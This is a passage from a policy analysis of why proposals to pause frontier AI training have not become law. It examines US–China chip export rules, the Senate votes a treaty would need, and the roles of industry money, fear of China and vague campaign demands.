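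Bessent gave that account in a television interview, where he also said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His government had acted on that view three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

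| Measure | What changes | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments can contact each other about AI incidents | All training, in both countries |
| Understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | A person takes part in any major military operation | All training, including for military systems |
| American chip rule, 16 November 2026 | Chinese developers find it harder to rent advanced chips abroad | American training, and Chinese training on other chips |

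Only the chip rule reduces the amount of training anyone can do, and it applies to one side. It may make a treaty harder to reach, because Chinese officials can cite it as proof that Washington wants to hold China back, whatever Washington says about safety. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the meeting as warm but lists chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. But export controls require governments to know where chips are, as a treaty would. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia now requires some cloud companies abroad to verify the location of its chips. Treaty inspectors could use the same technique.

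The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Cotidianul, *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale*, 2026). The agenda is not promising. American officials have cut it back and, as the headline of Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) suggests, see the summit largely as a setting for another meeting between Trump and Xi. The main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). AsiaOne expects the two presidents to deal with tariff cuts and their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

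### How many votes a treaty would need

If Trump or a later president signed a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to consent, or 67 if all 100 took part. The table compares this with the votes the Sanders–Casar bill would need if Trump vetoed it. The last column assumes that every Democrat votes in favour, which is generous.

| Decision | Votes needed | Republicans needed in the new Congress |
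|---|---|---|
| End Senate debate on a bill | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | Up to 31 |
| Consent to a treaty | 67 of 100 | 11 |

Passing the bill over Trump's veto would therefore take as many senators as approving a treaty, plus two-thirds of the House. A treaty might be easier to pass, because many Republican senators would support one that Trump had negotiated himself, but they would have to defy him to override his veto. The main obstacle is therefore finding a president who wants the treaty.

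Even a treaty the president supports can fail in the Senate, though. The Senate approved the New START treaty on nuclear weapons in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. But in 1999 it had rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, three years after Bill Clinton signed it. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect every small test, and senators would surely have the same doubt about small training runs.

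A president could avoid the two-thirds rule by asking both chambers to approve an agreement by simple majority, or by making one on his own authority. But a later president can abandon such an agreement more easily, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. So China would have good reason to insist on a full treaty before stopping its own frontier training.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. It is very unlikely to reject one that Xi has signed, so China's participation depends almost entirely on persuading the leadership, which the public cannot do through elections.

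### Why policy has not followed opinion

Many people who support a pause would prefer mandatory safety standards, so part of the gap between opinion and policy comes from reading too much into the polls. But Washington has not adopted those standards either. In June, Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily share new models with the government before release. The Standard reports that another of his policies, Executive Order 14409, rules out compulsory licensing. The FRONTIER Act has not passed, and Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic author may go ahead without her Republican partner. Campaigners might therefore fail even if they asked for something milder than a pause.

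American policy also often lags behind public opinion. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared polls on 1,779 proposed policies with what the government did. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it less than half the time. It is therefore not unusual that a ten-week-old bill with two-thirds support in one friendly poll has not passed.

**Low priority.** Voters may support a pause but cast their votes on other issues. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but the question combined the two subjects. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that about 45 local ballot measures dealt with data centres and that voters passed about 33 that restricted them. The main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain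 on infrastructure. Policy followed opinion quickly where people disliked something nearby and could vote on it directly, but voters have no comparable local grievance about superintelligence.

Some candidates addressed AI models and data centres together. Common Dreams reports that William Lawrence, a Democratic House candidate in Michigan, called for a pause on both. His result alone would show little about whether this position affected his vote, because Democrats gained seats across the country that year. A survey could test this better by showing thousands of voters pairs of invented candidates whose positions on a pause, data centres, prices and health care vary at random. If supporting a pause changed only one or two votes in a hundred, politicians would be right to ignore the issue.

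**Industry money.** AI companies and their investors can spend far more than PauseAI. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation. But in February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The Los Angeles Times noted that Trump has resisted oversight that Amodei, Altman and Musk have publicly called for. Either he is not simply doing what the industry wants, or its lobbyists are asking for something different in private.

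Retiring legislators could help show whether election pressures keep others from supporting a pause, because they need neither donations nor votes. If they supported a pause much more often than similar colleagues running again, those pressures would be holding the colleagues back. If they opposed it just as often, they probably believed their own arguments. Comparing legislators' votes with the money they received from AI companies would not answer the question, because companies give to people who already agree with them.

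**Fear of China.** Money and fear of China are both reasons to oppose a pause, so chip exports are a better case for telling their influence apart. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and people who fear China want to stop it. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In late October, the press reported that a woman close to Huang was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and within three weeks the government had tightened its rules on remote access. Lobbying worked while the subject got little public attention, and fear of China had more influence once it became a scandal. A pause would already get plenty of attention, so fear of China is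 probably a greater obstacle to it than money.

But fear of falling behind China can't be the whole explanation. A government with only that worry would be interested in rules that also bound China, and Xi has invited Washington to discuss some. Trump's stated objection in Shenzhen was to global regulation itself. He may also doubt that China would obey, or expect to win without rules. A more direct test for legislators would be a bill for a pause that began only after inspectors confirmed that China had paused too. If fear of China is stopping them, that bill should attract many more sponsors than the Sanders–Casar bill did.

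Vague demands may have limited how far public support has moved governments. Marchers in London want a pause, those in San Francisco want a treaty against superintelligence, and Ansari wants a pause, regulation and a ban. A sympathetic legislator might not know which to support. This explanation was more convincing before September. There is now a bill with a threshold, penalties and a department to enforce it, so if vagueness was the obstacle, the bill should gain sponsors once legislators have had time to read it. The political demand for a treaty is still vague, although drafts of a treaty exist. No bill in Congress calls on the president to open talks with China on a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. A short resolution that did would carry little political risk for its supporters, and the vote would show how many members want a treaty and not just a safer AI industry at home.
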